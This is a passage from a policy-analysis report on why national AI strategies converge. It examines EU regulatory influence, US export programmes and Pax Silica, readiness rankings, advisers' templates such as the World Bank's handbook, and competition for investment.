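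The *de facto* effect depends on what it costs a company to keep two versions of a product. Suppose a firm has built a compliant version for Europe, but would lose €2 million a year by selling it everywhere because some customers dislike the extra restrictions. If maintaining a separate version costs €5 million a year, the firm will sell the European one everywhere. If it costs €1 million, the firm will keep both. The cost tends to be high when compliance requires changes early in development, because the company then has to run two systems in parallel.

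Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the effect to vary by product. The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which they estimated make up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

A *de facto* effect changes products but can leave government documents unchanged. If a hospital in Nairobi buys a scanner that meets EU rules, Kenya's AI strategy does not become more like Europe's. Only the *de jure* effect can directly make strategies more alike, although Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a *de facto* effect can encourage a *de jure* one, since a country's companies lose little from rules they already follow.

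"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" describes four ways the *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt EU rules, could work. Governments may adopt the rules because they think them good, because the EU promotes them in international bodies, because companies already comply with them, or because the EU makes adoption a condition, for instance in trade rules. Only the last is plainly coercive. A government that borrows the AI Act's text because it seems well drafted has not given in to pressure, although many people cite the Brussels effect as proof of European power.

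Parts of the forecast have come true. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add requirements for general-purpose models, and the legislators did. Moldova's plans fit the predicted *de jure* effect, but as a candidate for EU membership it would have had to align with EU law even if the European market had no influence on it.

Few of the national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read concentrate on regulation, so there is little sign of a broad shift towards the EU's approach. This is only a rough check, because many of the strategies came out before the AI Act and a government can pass a law that its strategy never mentioned.

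The forecast was least accurate about the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because the US was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about that, but a country can also use its position to promote lighter regulation, and the US government has since begun to do so.

### American chips and export packages

The US government can refuse export licences for advanced chips, and it often changes the rules. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in its chip controls. Washington has also briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (Gahntz, 2026). A government planning a data centre therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms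 with Washington.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) shows most clearly what the United States wants in return. It set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and says that the United States must ensure that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". It tells the State Department to help partner countries create "pro innovation" regulation, and to analyse foreign rules that could put American products at a disadvantage. Its tools include loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

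The programme's detailed conditions fall mostly on sellers. The Commerce Department's call for proposals, in the Federal Register (2026), asks groups of companies to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and no package may include open-weight models from "countries of concern", a category that covers China. Local partners in the buyer's country must also be free of control from those countries. This rule limits who may install a system in the buyer's market, but it does not require the buyer to rewrite its AI strategy.

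The American programme came too late to explain most existing strategies. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then, 95 countries had had strategies for almost a year. The groups' packages get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance.

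The American export programme could still affect revisions to national strategies. Gahntz suggests that Washington might make access to restricted technology depend on buying American products across the board, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that choose American AI over Chinese or domestic systems. He also suggests another reading, in which the administration has no coherent plan and the programme mostly helps companies that were already selling abroad. The call for proposals gives some support to the second reading because it sets no strategic priority among countries or regions. If Washington hasn't made its demands clear, other governments can hardly adjust their policies to meet them.

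### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, the partnership had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI policy.

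The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists shared beliefs and intentions. Signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and will cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology. The implied bargain is that countries get access if they limit their dealings with Chinese suppliers, although the text doesn't name China or set a penalty for leaving. It also doesn't call for any country to adopt or amend a national AI strategy.

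The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* comes closer to policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the statement's wording is milder. Its signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance innovation and investment, and a government could sign that sentence and still pass a demanding safety law. Signing would also be easy for a government that already held this view, as most do according to Radu's study. If a government's later strategy repeated the statement's language, that would therefore be weak evidence of American pressure unless its earlier strategy had taken a different position.

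Neither text contains a duty to evaluate AI models. The declaration describes trustworthy systems as essential to security but gives no method for establishing that a system is trustworthy. The word "test" appears once in the joint statement, among the things companies should be free to do. A country could align completely with Pax Silica without adopting any safety provision.

The export packages include cybersecurity, which protects a system from intruders but does not show whether its model has dangerous abilities. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed adding tools that would let buyer countries evaluate the models. If the Commerce Department made these tools a standard part of each package, safety testing could spread along with the chips.

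### Chinese support and rival offers

China influences sovereign AI programmes partly through its models. CNAS found Chinese models in the national projects of six countries, having seen almost none before 2025. The closest tie is in Kazakhstan, where the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for the national model, AlemLLM, and reportedly supplied a proprietary base model. The other five, including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, use Alibaba's Qwen.

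Kazakhstan's arrangement creates more dependence than the others do, because a proprietary base may leave the government relying on the supplier for repairs and updates. The developer of an open-weight model can stop releasing new versions but cannot take back one that a government has already downloaded. In either case, the help shaped a model, and CNAS does not connect it to any change in a national strategy. According to a contributor to *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a publication from Fudan University in Shanghai, China's official position is that AI governance should respect national sovereignty. Open demands on other countries' policies would be hard to reconcile with that position, but it does not show what negotiators ask for in private.

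A state that can turn to rival suppliers depends less on each of them. The United Arab Emirates joined the US-led Pax Silica soon after its launch and is to host a large data centre for OpenAI, yet one of its national projects uses Qwen, a Chinese model. Chatham House argues that the Emirati government has used the competition between the United States and China to win investment, bargaining with its cheap electricity and public wealth. Saudi Arabia has set up its own national AI company, while its government uses cloud services from Huawei.

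Even a close ally can accept American leadership on supply chains while rejecting dependence on the United States elsewhere. South Korea was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, six months after its government announced $75 billion for sovereign AI. According to Brussels Report (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that pursuing "digital sovereignty" leads countries into duplicate investments. If American pressure were the main force behind national AI programmes, 67 governments would probably not be paying for that duplication.

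## The view that governments copy leaders when they are unsure what works

A government can also adopt another country's policy without any pressure from abroad. Nobody yet knows which AI policies work. A research programme may take ten years to show results, and even then it is hard to separate its effect from the effects of the universities and companies the country already had. A ministry that has to publish a strategy this year can't wait that long, but it can copy countries that look successful.

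Copying also gives officials a defense if a policy fails. A minister who followed Singapore's example can point out that one of the most admired governments in the field made the same choice, while a minister with an original policy cannot.

This explanation, known as mimetic isomorphism, can account for strategies that no lender or ally demanded. It would also explain why governments share goals and general language but use different policy instruments, since a ministry can copy a goal quickly but needs money and staff to run a subsidy scheme.

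The earliest strategies, however, were not close copies of one another. Radu's *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) examined twelve strategies from 2017 to 2019 and found that their content and approach varied, even though governments had released them one after another. Most of these governments did prefer ethical principles to binding rules. If copying explains much, it probably explains more about the later adopters, who had more models to choose from.

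### Copying and learning

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning from imitation. Policymakers who learn adopt another government's policy because they have seen it work, while those who imitate adopt it because they admire that government and want to resemble it.

Shipan and Volden tried to distinguish imitation from learning in the spread of anti-smoking laws among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. To measure imitation, they checked whether a city became more likely to pass a law after a larger city nearby had done so. To measure learning, they used the share of the state's population already living under similar local laws, on the assumption that a policy many places have adopted and kept is probably working. They found evidence of both, along with economic competition and coercion. The effect of imitation faded soonest,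 and large cities were better at learning from others than small ones were.

Their measure of learning would not work well for AI strategies. Cities that kept a smoking ban had lived with its consequences, but a government can keep an AI strategy for years without carrying it out, so 95 strategies are weak evidence that strategies work. To show that a government learned, a researcher would need evidence of results from before the decision, and some sign that officials would have decided differently if those results had been bad.

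Estonia comes closer than most countries to learning from experience. Its AI Leap programme, which brings AI into schools, takes inspiration from Tiger Leap, its own digital programme of the 1990s. Estonian officials have had about three decades to observe the results of that earlier programme.

### How rankings feed copying

A government that wants to copy a successful country first has to decide which countries are successful, and it can use a ranking to do so. One of the best known is the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. The Policy Capacity pillar covers whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, commits resources to it and cooperates with other countries. A published strategy is the most obvious evidence of such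 a vision.

The ranking table lists each country's rank and pillar scores, but not the pillar weights. The weights can't be equal, because South Korea ranks below the Netherlands despite having a higher plain average (80.5 against 79.9). The top 30 countries fall in exactly the published order if the weights are 10 per cent each for Policy Capacity and Resilience, 15 per cent each for Governance and Public Sector Adoption, and 25 per cent each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion. The true weights must therefore be these or very close to them.

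Bolivia, in 139th place, scored zero on Policy Capacity. With the inferred weights, its total is about 27.5 out of 100:

| Pillar | Weight | Bolivia's score | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 32.51 | 8.13 |
| Governance | 15% | 43.50 | 6.52 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 44.98 | 6.75 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 13.55 | 3.39 |
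| Resilience | 10% | 26.92 | 2.69 |
| Total | 100% | | 27.48 |

Suppose Bolivia's government published a strategy and the country's Policy Capacity score rose to 49.5, the same as two recent adopters, Ethiopia and Nepal. Bolivia's total would rise by 10 per cent of 49.5, or 4.95 points, to 32.43. If no other country's score changed, Bolivia would move up 17 places, to 122nd. Publishing a strategy would cost far less than gaining as many points from AI Infrastructure, where Bolivia would have to raise its score from 32.5 to 52.3, roughly the level of Greece.

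The example probably overstates how much the document alone would add to a country's score, because the pillar also covers resources and international cooperation. A high policy score can also raise a country's overall rank only so far. Egypt shares the top Policy Capacity score of 100 with Britain, Serbia and Australia, but ranks 52nd overall.

Other indexes give government policy more weight. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has an AI Policy pillar with 17 indicators, covering government frameworks and government-led initiatives. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gives that pillar 60 per cent of the weight in the combined score, but it deducts points for AI systems that the compilers class as posing unacceptable risks.

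Governments pay attention to their places in AI rankings. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised a rise of 16 places in the Oxford Insights index, from 76th to 60th. A corrected edition a month later put the country 58th. But the method had changed since the 2024 edition, which *Data Critique* describes as having 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. Some of Kazakhstan's rise may therefore have come from the new scoring, and a government that published a strategy before 2025 can't have been responding to the current weights.

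Some governments set ranking targets in their AI strategies. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, cites a Saudi strategy that aims to place the country in the top 15 in AI and the top ten in an open-data index. He argues that governments "invest for the index", spending on what raises a score rather than on what their citizens need. He adds, on what he calls anecdotal evidence, that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indexes such as Oxford's, though they had almost no money to carry them out. The detail about English fits poorly with the Spanish-only strategies that Faveri and Bhasin list. Showing that governments like to rise in rankings is much easier than showing that any of them published a strategy for that reason.

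Rankings may influence what governments copy more than whether they publish a strategy at all. *Hungary and AI* (2025), a comparison of Hungary with Singapore, cites the 2022 Oxford Insights index, in which Singapore came second and Hungary 42nd, and concludes that Hungary has much room to improve its strategy, talent and infrastructure. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since Singapore ranks high partly because it has the kind of policies the index counts, and its high rank then becomes a reason for others to adopt them.

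A high rank can also have little to do with policy. Iida and colleagues attribute the United States' first place to its private companies, research institutions and computing infrastructure, much of which existed before any American AI strategy. Another government could copy that strategy and still have none of these.

The rankings differ on which countries lead. Levy Yeyati compared five major indexes and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. The Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund indexes were close, at 0.93, but two others had a correlation of only 0.05. Estonia came fifth in the IMF's index and 32nd in one by Tortoise Media. The results differ partly because the indexes measure different things and cover different countries. Still, a ministry that picks its model from a ranking may be choosing whichever country does well on one compiler's definition.

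### Traces of borrowing in the documents

The plainest sign of copying is a citation. Kenya's 2025 strategy cites the African Union's continental strategy and calls it a "robust framework" for responsible and ethical use. The Kenyan drafters therefore at least knew of the Union's text, which similarity between the two documents could not establish. But the citation doesn't show how much they took from it, since a government may cite a regional strategy out of courtesy after settling its own policy.

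Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025), by the team whose topic model found the Latin American "axis" cluster, proposes that states learn from one another along old colonial and linguistic ties. It suggests that some Latin American governments picked up the emphasis on *ejes* (axes) from Spain's plan. At a 2023 conference on AI, the team noticed several Spanish officials alongside representatives of Latin American and Caribbean states. The team also found a cluster around Britain and the Commonwealth.

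The team presents this as a hypothesis, and it needs more support. Officials who meet at a conference have a chance to borrow from one another, but that doesn't show that they did. Checking the order of publication would help test the idea. If the Latin American plans published before Spain's also used *ejes*, the word can't have come from Spain's strategy.

Governments don't always borrow from stronger states. J.P. Singh writes in the Arab News article *AI's shadow global governance* that many developing countries are emulating India Stack, India's public system for digital identity and payments. This looks more like learning, because India Stack is a working system, which is much easier to judge than a strategy. Other governments can see whether people use it and whether the payments go through.

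Reused passages would be better evidence of copying than shared themes, but neither a codebook nor a topic model would detect a copied paragraph. A researcher would need to search for long runs of identical words, set aside phrases that both governments took from a common source, and check which document came first. Mistakes are especially useful because coincidence is very unlikely when two strategies contain the same wrong figure, or when one assigns a task to an agency that exists only in the other country.

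Machine-written drafts make it harder to tell whether one government copied another. Two ministries that give the same chatbot similar instructions could receive similar paragraphs, even if neither has read the other's strategy. The resemblance would come from the shared tool and the texts it was trained on rather than from one government's decision to follow another.

### A Dutch review of foreign strategies

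Reviews of other countries' policies show borrowing before a government has written its own text. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned one from the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, while preparing a strategy for AI diplomacy. In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) examined Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore. They chose countries that had strong AI policies or led in some part of the field, such as safety, and looked for "best practices" that Dutch policymakers could use.

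Heijmans and colleagues scored each country on its research into AI safety and auditing, its attention to responsibility, privacy and sovereignty, its promotion of investment, and its efforts to build international agreement. They based the scores on policy documents, other desk research, and meetings with experts and national representatives. The scores reflect what governments do and emphasise, but provide little evidence of whether any of it has worked. Heijmans and colleagues write that most of the policies are too new to evaluate meaningfully.

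They do report a few results. French investment of about €1.5 billion between 2018 and 2022, they say, helped the country reach 81 AI laboratories in 2021, the most in Europe. They also attribute Singapore's high rankings in AI skills and adoption to government training programmes. The rankings may show that Singapore's workers are skilled, but not that the programmes are the reason.

By Shipan and Volden's standard, the Dutch government could not yet learn from the study which of these policies succeed, but it could learn other useful things, such as what they cost. Denmark's government, for example, set aside DKK 62.5 million (about €8.4 million) for 2024–2027 to fund a research centre, Danish-language models and open text data. A Dutch official can use that figure to judge whether a similar programme is affordable, even if nobody knows yet what the Danish one will achieve.

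Heijmans and colleagues call Singapore's approach "a compelling model for similar nations", mainly because Singapore, like the Netherlands, is small and has limited resources. They also advise the Dutch government to start from its own interests rather than simply copy others. They would adopt Singapore's practice of concentrating on a few niches. Singapore chose manufacturing, finance, transport and logistics, and biomedical science. For the Netherlands, they suggest fields in which leading Dutch firms own valuable data, and perhaps the international law of AI, since The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice.

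The study is good evidence that a rich government with its own experts, and its own AI plan since 2019, still looks at what other countries do before writing a new strategy. It can't show that the government copied anything. Showing that would require comparing the finished diplomacy strategy with earlier Dutch policy and with the four foreign models.

### Borrowing by states with few experts

Copying can be a sensible choice. A ministry with three AI specialists can't review every option, and a policy it copies may well be better than one it would have devised itself. Starting from a foreign model also leaves those specialists more time for the parts that depend on local conditions. Shipan and Volden found small American cities less able to learn, but those cities may have been right to follow larger neighbours with more staff.

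Copying can be sensible for one government and still leave governments as a group knowing less. Suppose five governments must each choose between two policies, and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one if it judges for itself. If all five judge independently, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, even though all five agree. A government that could do no better than toss a coin gains by copying, because its chance of being right rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But its choice gives other governments no new information, and a sixth government that treats the five adoptions as independent judgements will be far too confident.

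The danger is smaller when governments alter what they borrow, because different versions can produce different results that others can learn from. France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in February 2025, after Britain had set up its own safety institute. If the French government took the idea from Britain, it changed the organisation a good deal. INESIA mainly coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology and testing laboratory, though it also does some research. According to Heijmans and colleagues, it is explicitly not a new legal body. The French government similarly runs its AI strategy through three existing ministries.

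## The view that international organisations and advisers supply the template

On this view, the people who write national AI strategies may agree on what belongs in one before they start, because they go to the same conferences, consult the same advisers and use the same handbooks. Two governments could then produce similar documents without pressure from abroad and without admiring each other's policies.

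This explanation, normative isomorphism, fits Radu's finding that governments address the same problems but propose different solutions, since they can get headings from a handbook but not money or laws. It would also explain why governments that depend on different powers still use similar headings.

This view does not explain the first national AI strategies, which came out in 2017, two years before the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles. To show that it explains a later strategy, a researcher would have to find a template older than the strategy and show that the drafters used it.

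### Principles and questionnaires

Norway's 2020 strategy shows the clearest trace of a template. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) quotes a passage from it that credits the OECD and lists the five values in the OECD's principles: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The Norwegian drafters therefore had the OECD's text and reproduced its headings. The OECD also keeps an online library of national AI policies, so drafters can quickly see what other governments have put in theirs.

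UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 and offers governments a long questionnaire to assess how ready they are to apply AI ethically. The questionnaire covers law, culture, the economy, science, education and infrastructure. About 50 countries have used it.

A questionnaire can shape a strategy even if it contains no recommendations. Officials who have spent months answering questions about data protection and schools already have the material for chapters on both. But the number of assessments doesn't show how many led to a strategy or changed one. In Moldova, for example, the effect of the readiness report is hard to separate from the effect of EU accession.

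### The World Bank's handbook

The World Bank published the most detailed template in June 2025. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025) analyses more than 30 national strategies and turns their most common subjects into a set of building blocks. Four are foundations: connectivity, compute, "context" (mainly local data) and "competency" (skills). Two more, responsible AI and an innovation ecosystem, are enablers. The remaining blocks are the uses of AI in particular sectors and the people and organisations affected.

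The handbook also sets out the work in seven modules:

1. Choose a lead ministry and appoint a task force.
2. Review existing policies, list the people to consult and assess the country's readiness.
3. Write the objectives, mission and vision.
4. Choose priority sectors and group the strategy under pillars, preferably five to eight.
5. Find gaps in current policy and design measurable actions to fill them.
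6. Assign responsibilities and decide how to track results.
7. Launch the strategy, monitor it and adjust it.

A ministry could start work with little more than the handbook, which includes sample terms of reference for the task force, with blanks for the country's name and the number of pillars, and a guide to running interviews and workshops. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya describe their advice as neither normative nor prescriptive, and they say that some countries may not need a separate AI strategy. Still, a small team with a deadline will probably keep most of the headings it is given.

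The handbook came too late to explain existing strategies. Governments usually take eight to ten months to write a strategy, according to Bjurman Bergman and Appaya. A government that began on the day the handbook was published would have finished between February and April 2026, after the end of Faveri and Bhasin's count of 95. The Bank's staff may have given similar advice earlier. For example, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union hosts World Bank slides from March 2025, *Emerging Global Trends in AI Governance*, but these show only that the Bank's material was in circulation.

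The earlier strategies probably shaped the handbook first. The handbook could now shape new strategies, because a government that follows it will write something close to the average of the earlier ones. If the Bank's staff then analyse the new strategies for a second edition, the same building blocks will look even more firmly established, though nobody will have tested whether they work.

A handbook can also pass on mistakes. One annex summarises how five countries train people in AI. The entry for Brazil includes "Presidential awards and recognitions" for young faculty and priority for AI in "federal fellowship and service programs". Most of this entry matches, nearly word for word, an executive order on AI that President Trump signed in February 2019. Brazil's strategy may have described the American order as a foreign example, and the Bank's team may have lost that distinction when it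 translated the document with an AI model. A ministry that borrowed from this entry would be adopting American policy believing it was Brazilian. A later strategy that repeated these items and credited Brazil would be good evidence that its drafters used the handbook.

### Rwanda's headings beside the Bank's

Rwanda's ministry for information technology led the work on the country's 2023 AI policy, with support from several outside partners. The policy's five objectives correspond closely to the World Bank's building blocks, but so do the eight "strands" of Ireland's 2021 strategy. Ireland is a useful comparison because, as a rich country, it does not need the Bank's development advice.

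| World Bank building block | Rwanda's objectives | Ireland's strands |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and compute | No separate objective | A supportive and secure infrastructure |
| Context (data) | An open, secure, trusted data ecosystem | Part of the infrastructure strand |
| Competency | 21st century skills and AI literacy | AI education, skills and talent |
| Responsible AI | Becoming a "responsible AI champion" | Governance that promotes trustworthy AI |
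| Innovation ecosystem | Becoming "Africa's AI lab" | A strong AI innovation ecosystem |
| Uses in business | Responsible adoption in the private sector | Adoption in Irish enterprise |
| Uses in government | Public sector transformation | AI serving the public |

If anything, Ireland's headings match the Bank's more closely than Rwanda's do, so the match can't show that foreign partners supplied Rwanda's headings. It also can't show that either government followed the handbook, which is newer than both documents and uses them as examples.

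The headings are also so broad that a competent drafter could come up with them without help. The partners' contracts and early drafts would be better evidence, because they could show whether a heading was in the adviser's outline before the ministry had discussed it.

Rwanda's plan is more distinctive in its details than in its headings. Under skills, it proposes tax relief and grants for employers who retrain their staff, an industry-led apprenticeship programme and a yearly calendar of AI meet-ups, and it names a body responsible for each. Other governments may have similar schemes, but these details would not have come from a list of building blocks.

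### Consultancies and institutes

Consultancies offer templates too. The *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026), published by the Boston Consulting Group and Japan's aid agency, JICA, is based on JICA's work in countries including Egypt, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. It has five pillars: policy and global partnership, competitiveness, enablers (skills and finance), infrastructure (data and compute), and safety and governance. Most of the World Bank's building blocks fit under one of these pillars. Both templates also refer governments to the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, so a ministry that consulted both would get much the same advice.

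The playbook's best-documented cases are about what happened after a government wrote its strategy. Vietnam's government published a strategy in 2021, and in 2024 JICA began helping with a plan to train specialists. Egypt's government also had a strategy before it asked JICA to help choose projects. These cases are good evidence that advisers influence how governments carry out their strategies, but weak evidence that advisers wrote them.

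Advisers can also reach governments that never hired them. Where the World Bank's handbook recommends that policymakers make computing power affordable, it cites a paper on access to compute by the Tony Blair Institute, a London organisation that advises governments. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also cite a Tunisian AI strategy that they list as unpublished. They had apparently seen it before the public did, and the normative explanation requires this kind of contact between drafters and advisers.

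Some advisers have a commercial interest in more countries adopting strategies. BCG and JICA argue that poorer countries urgently need them, partly because more than 70 per cent of the 73 economies in BCG's own index score below the global average on skills, research investment and participation in AI. But a few high scores can raise the average above almost every other country's score. If one country scores 100 and nine score 10, the average is 19 and 90 per cent of countries fall below it. Being below average therefore doesn't show that the nine need better policies, though they may well need them.

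### How shared language gets into a strategy

Bucher and colleagues had closer contact than most researchers with the people who write these documents. They analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. They also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies, and one of the three researchers sat on three national drafting committees over six months. Their findings about language come from the documents, while the interviews and committee work provided background and a check on their interpretations.

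They found three recurring stories. In the first, AI should serve people and respect values such as fairness. In the second, AI is already part of the nation and of daily life. The Czech strategy points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot", and the Finnish one mentions asking Siri for advice. The third story combines hope and fear, then sets out what particular groups should do. Belgium's strategy promises more time for family and creativity, and warns that the country risks "falling behind".

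To check their reading, Bucher and colleagues ran a program that classes each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in most of the documents. Iceland's strategy put most of its warnings near the beginning, while Belgium's and Austria's spread them throughout. The program relies on a list of words with emotional scores, which is a crude way to read a policy document, but its results support the finding that governments tell similar stories in different ways.

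Bucher and colleagues see "a degree of isomorphism" in this. They do not establish who introduced the shared language, and their interviews suggest more than one source. One adviser recalled a country in which the president imposed the rhetoric. This account is weak evidence for the normative explanation, which depends on drafters and their professional standards. The president may have picked up the language from advisers or from another head of government.

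Fear of blame is another possible source of standard language, and it can also lead governments to copy admired countries. Earlier researchers suggested that governments use familiar stories about AI to avoid criticism, and Bucher and colleagues report that what they saw informally on the committees was consistent with this. Standard language could therefore survive many rounds of editing even if nobody on the committee feels strongly about it.

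The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, partway through the study period, so a researcher could check whether the five values, in the OECD's wording, became more common afterwards. Bucher and colleagues did not do this. If the same phrases were just as common before, the OECD probably collected language that governments already shared. The committee records could also show who proposed each phrase and what they had been reading.

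### What the templates leave out

These templates spread ethical language much more than they spread safety provisions for advanced AI. The OECD's principles call for systems to be robust and safe, but a government can endorse that value without creating any body to check whether systems meet it. UNESCO's assessment covers a country's readiness to use AI responsibly, not whether a powerful model has dangerous abilities.

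The World Bank's handbook warns about bias, privacy and lost jobs. It summarises the G7's Hiroshima principles, under which companies that develop advanced AI should identify and reduce risks, and it mentions the international summits that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. But neither its building blocks nor its sample terms of reference include a safety institute or a duty to evaluate advanced models. The nearest equivalent is a suggestion that health regulators set clear rules for evaluating and approving AI diagnostic tools. Such rules could protect patients but would not apply to a general-purpose model that can help someone attack a computer network.

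BCG and JICA make "AI Safety and Governance" one of their five pillars. The pillar covers ethical principles, regulation, oversight bodies, and tools for detecting bias and explaining a system's decisions. Its four key questions for governments are whether they need new laws, how to enforce them, how to fit global norms to local needs, and where to get safety tools. Elsewhere in the playbook, BCG and JICA mention that a central AI authority could require adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. A government could answer all four questions and still have nobody able to evaluate an advanced model. Naming safety in its strategy would meet only the first of the five tests of substance.

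There is a reasonable case for leaving advanced AI out of the handbook. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya write mainly for low- and middle-income countries, few of which develop the most powerful models. Low-income countries account for only about 1 per cent of traffic to generative AI tools, and many of their ministries have more immediate problems, such as unreliable electricity. A national institute for testing frontier models might be a poor use of their few specialists. But foreign models can harm people in these countries too, and a handbook could use a paragraph to recommend that governments share a testing body or require evidence of testing when they buy a system.

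This omission limits how well the explanation accounts for safety provisions. If a government that used one of these templates later set up a safety institute, it probably got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from the international network of safety institutes. If safety provisions were added to the templates, they could spread quickly because many drafters would see them at the same time, though their governments might not fund them.

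### Whether advisers displace local priorities

Critics of outside advisers worry that a government will end up with the adviser's priorities instead of its own. In the World Bank's handbook, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya concede much of this. They warn that foreign partners may leave a country's own officials with less experience, and may lack the local knowledge to design suitable policies or the authority to assign work to ministries. They advise governments to keep control of the process, pair foreign experts with local ones and keep all the documents. They also advise against relying too heavily on foreign examples, because nobody has good evidence yet about which AI policies work. Yet they suggest using foreign examples to make a policy more credible at home, which could encourage officials to borrow policies for appearance's sake.

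JICA's work in Egypt shows why the criticism is hard to settle. In 2024 Egypt's communications ministry and JICA cut a list of more than 100 possible AI projects to 11 and then chose four: early diagnosis of disease, a more efficient electricity grid, a facility for testing AI products under supervision, and a national centre for AI skills and research. The criteria included relevance to the Egyptian government's agenda and the likely benefit to society, but also JICA's areas of excellence and the fit with its existing work in Egypt.

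The reply to the critics is that governments ask for this help and choose what to take from it. Egypt's government already had a strategy, and it took part in several rounds of selection. The aid agency JICA also had good reason to favour projects it knew how to run, since the four were projects for it to support rather than a complete list of Egypt's priorities. The result was also not unusual, because 25 of the 30 national strategies that World Bank staff analysed made healthcare a priority.

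Even so, a government with a small budget may treat the projects that attract foreign support as its priorities because those are the ones that go ahead. One way to test this would be to rank the original list again using only the Egyptian government's criteria. If the same four projects came out on top, JICA's preferences made little difference to the choice, but if they fell well down the list, the critics would have a strong case, even though Egypt's government requested the help and agreed to the result.

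## Competition, common pressures and how to tell the explanations apart

Governments can end up with similar strategies without pressure, admiration or shared advisers. They may be competing for the same investors, or the same event may have affected them all at about the same time. Either can produce the same pattern of dates and documents as the other explanations, which makes those explanations harder to test.

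### Rivalry for investment

A government may adopt a policy it doesn't much like because a rival has adopted it. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) describes how this works. Many governments would prefer to regulate heavily and spend generously, and can do so as long as their rivals do the same. Once one government cuts taxes or loosens its rules, the others risk losing investment and jobs unless they follow. They face this pressure even if the new policy doesn't work, as long as investors believe it does.

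This kind of rivalry arises only when a policy affects where companies invest or what they can export, and does so fairly soon, since few governments will give up a favoured policy for a benefit decades away. Governments also have to know who their rivals are, and these are usually countries like themselves rather than the leading ones. Gilardi gives the example of treaties that protect foreign investors. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other countries selling coffee to Europe have signed, but not if the other signatories sell steel to North America. In AI, a ministry looking for a policy to copy might turn to Singapore, while one competing for a data centre would watch whichever neighbour is also bidding for it.

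A national AI strategy doesn't meet these conditions very well. A company choosing a site for a data centre cares about electricity, taxes and permits, and a promise to become an AI leader changes none of them. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a collection of statistical studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report that competition helped to spread corporate tax reform and investment treaties, which directly affect investors' returns. It did not noticeably spread privatisation or cuts in the public workforce, whose effects on returns were less clear. Competition should therefore explain tax breaks for data centres better than strategy documents.

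Competition can also make rules stricter. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers had to meet them to keep selling there, and once they had paid for cleaner cars they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Gilardi cites research that found a comparable effect for labour rights, which tend to be stronger in countries whose trading partners protect them. The effect was larger on labour laws than on how governments treated workers in practice. Safety duties for AI could also spread through trade more in law than in practice.

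### Separate responses to the same event

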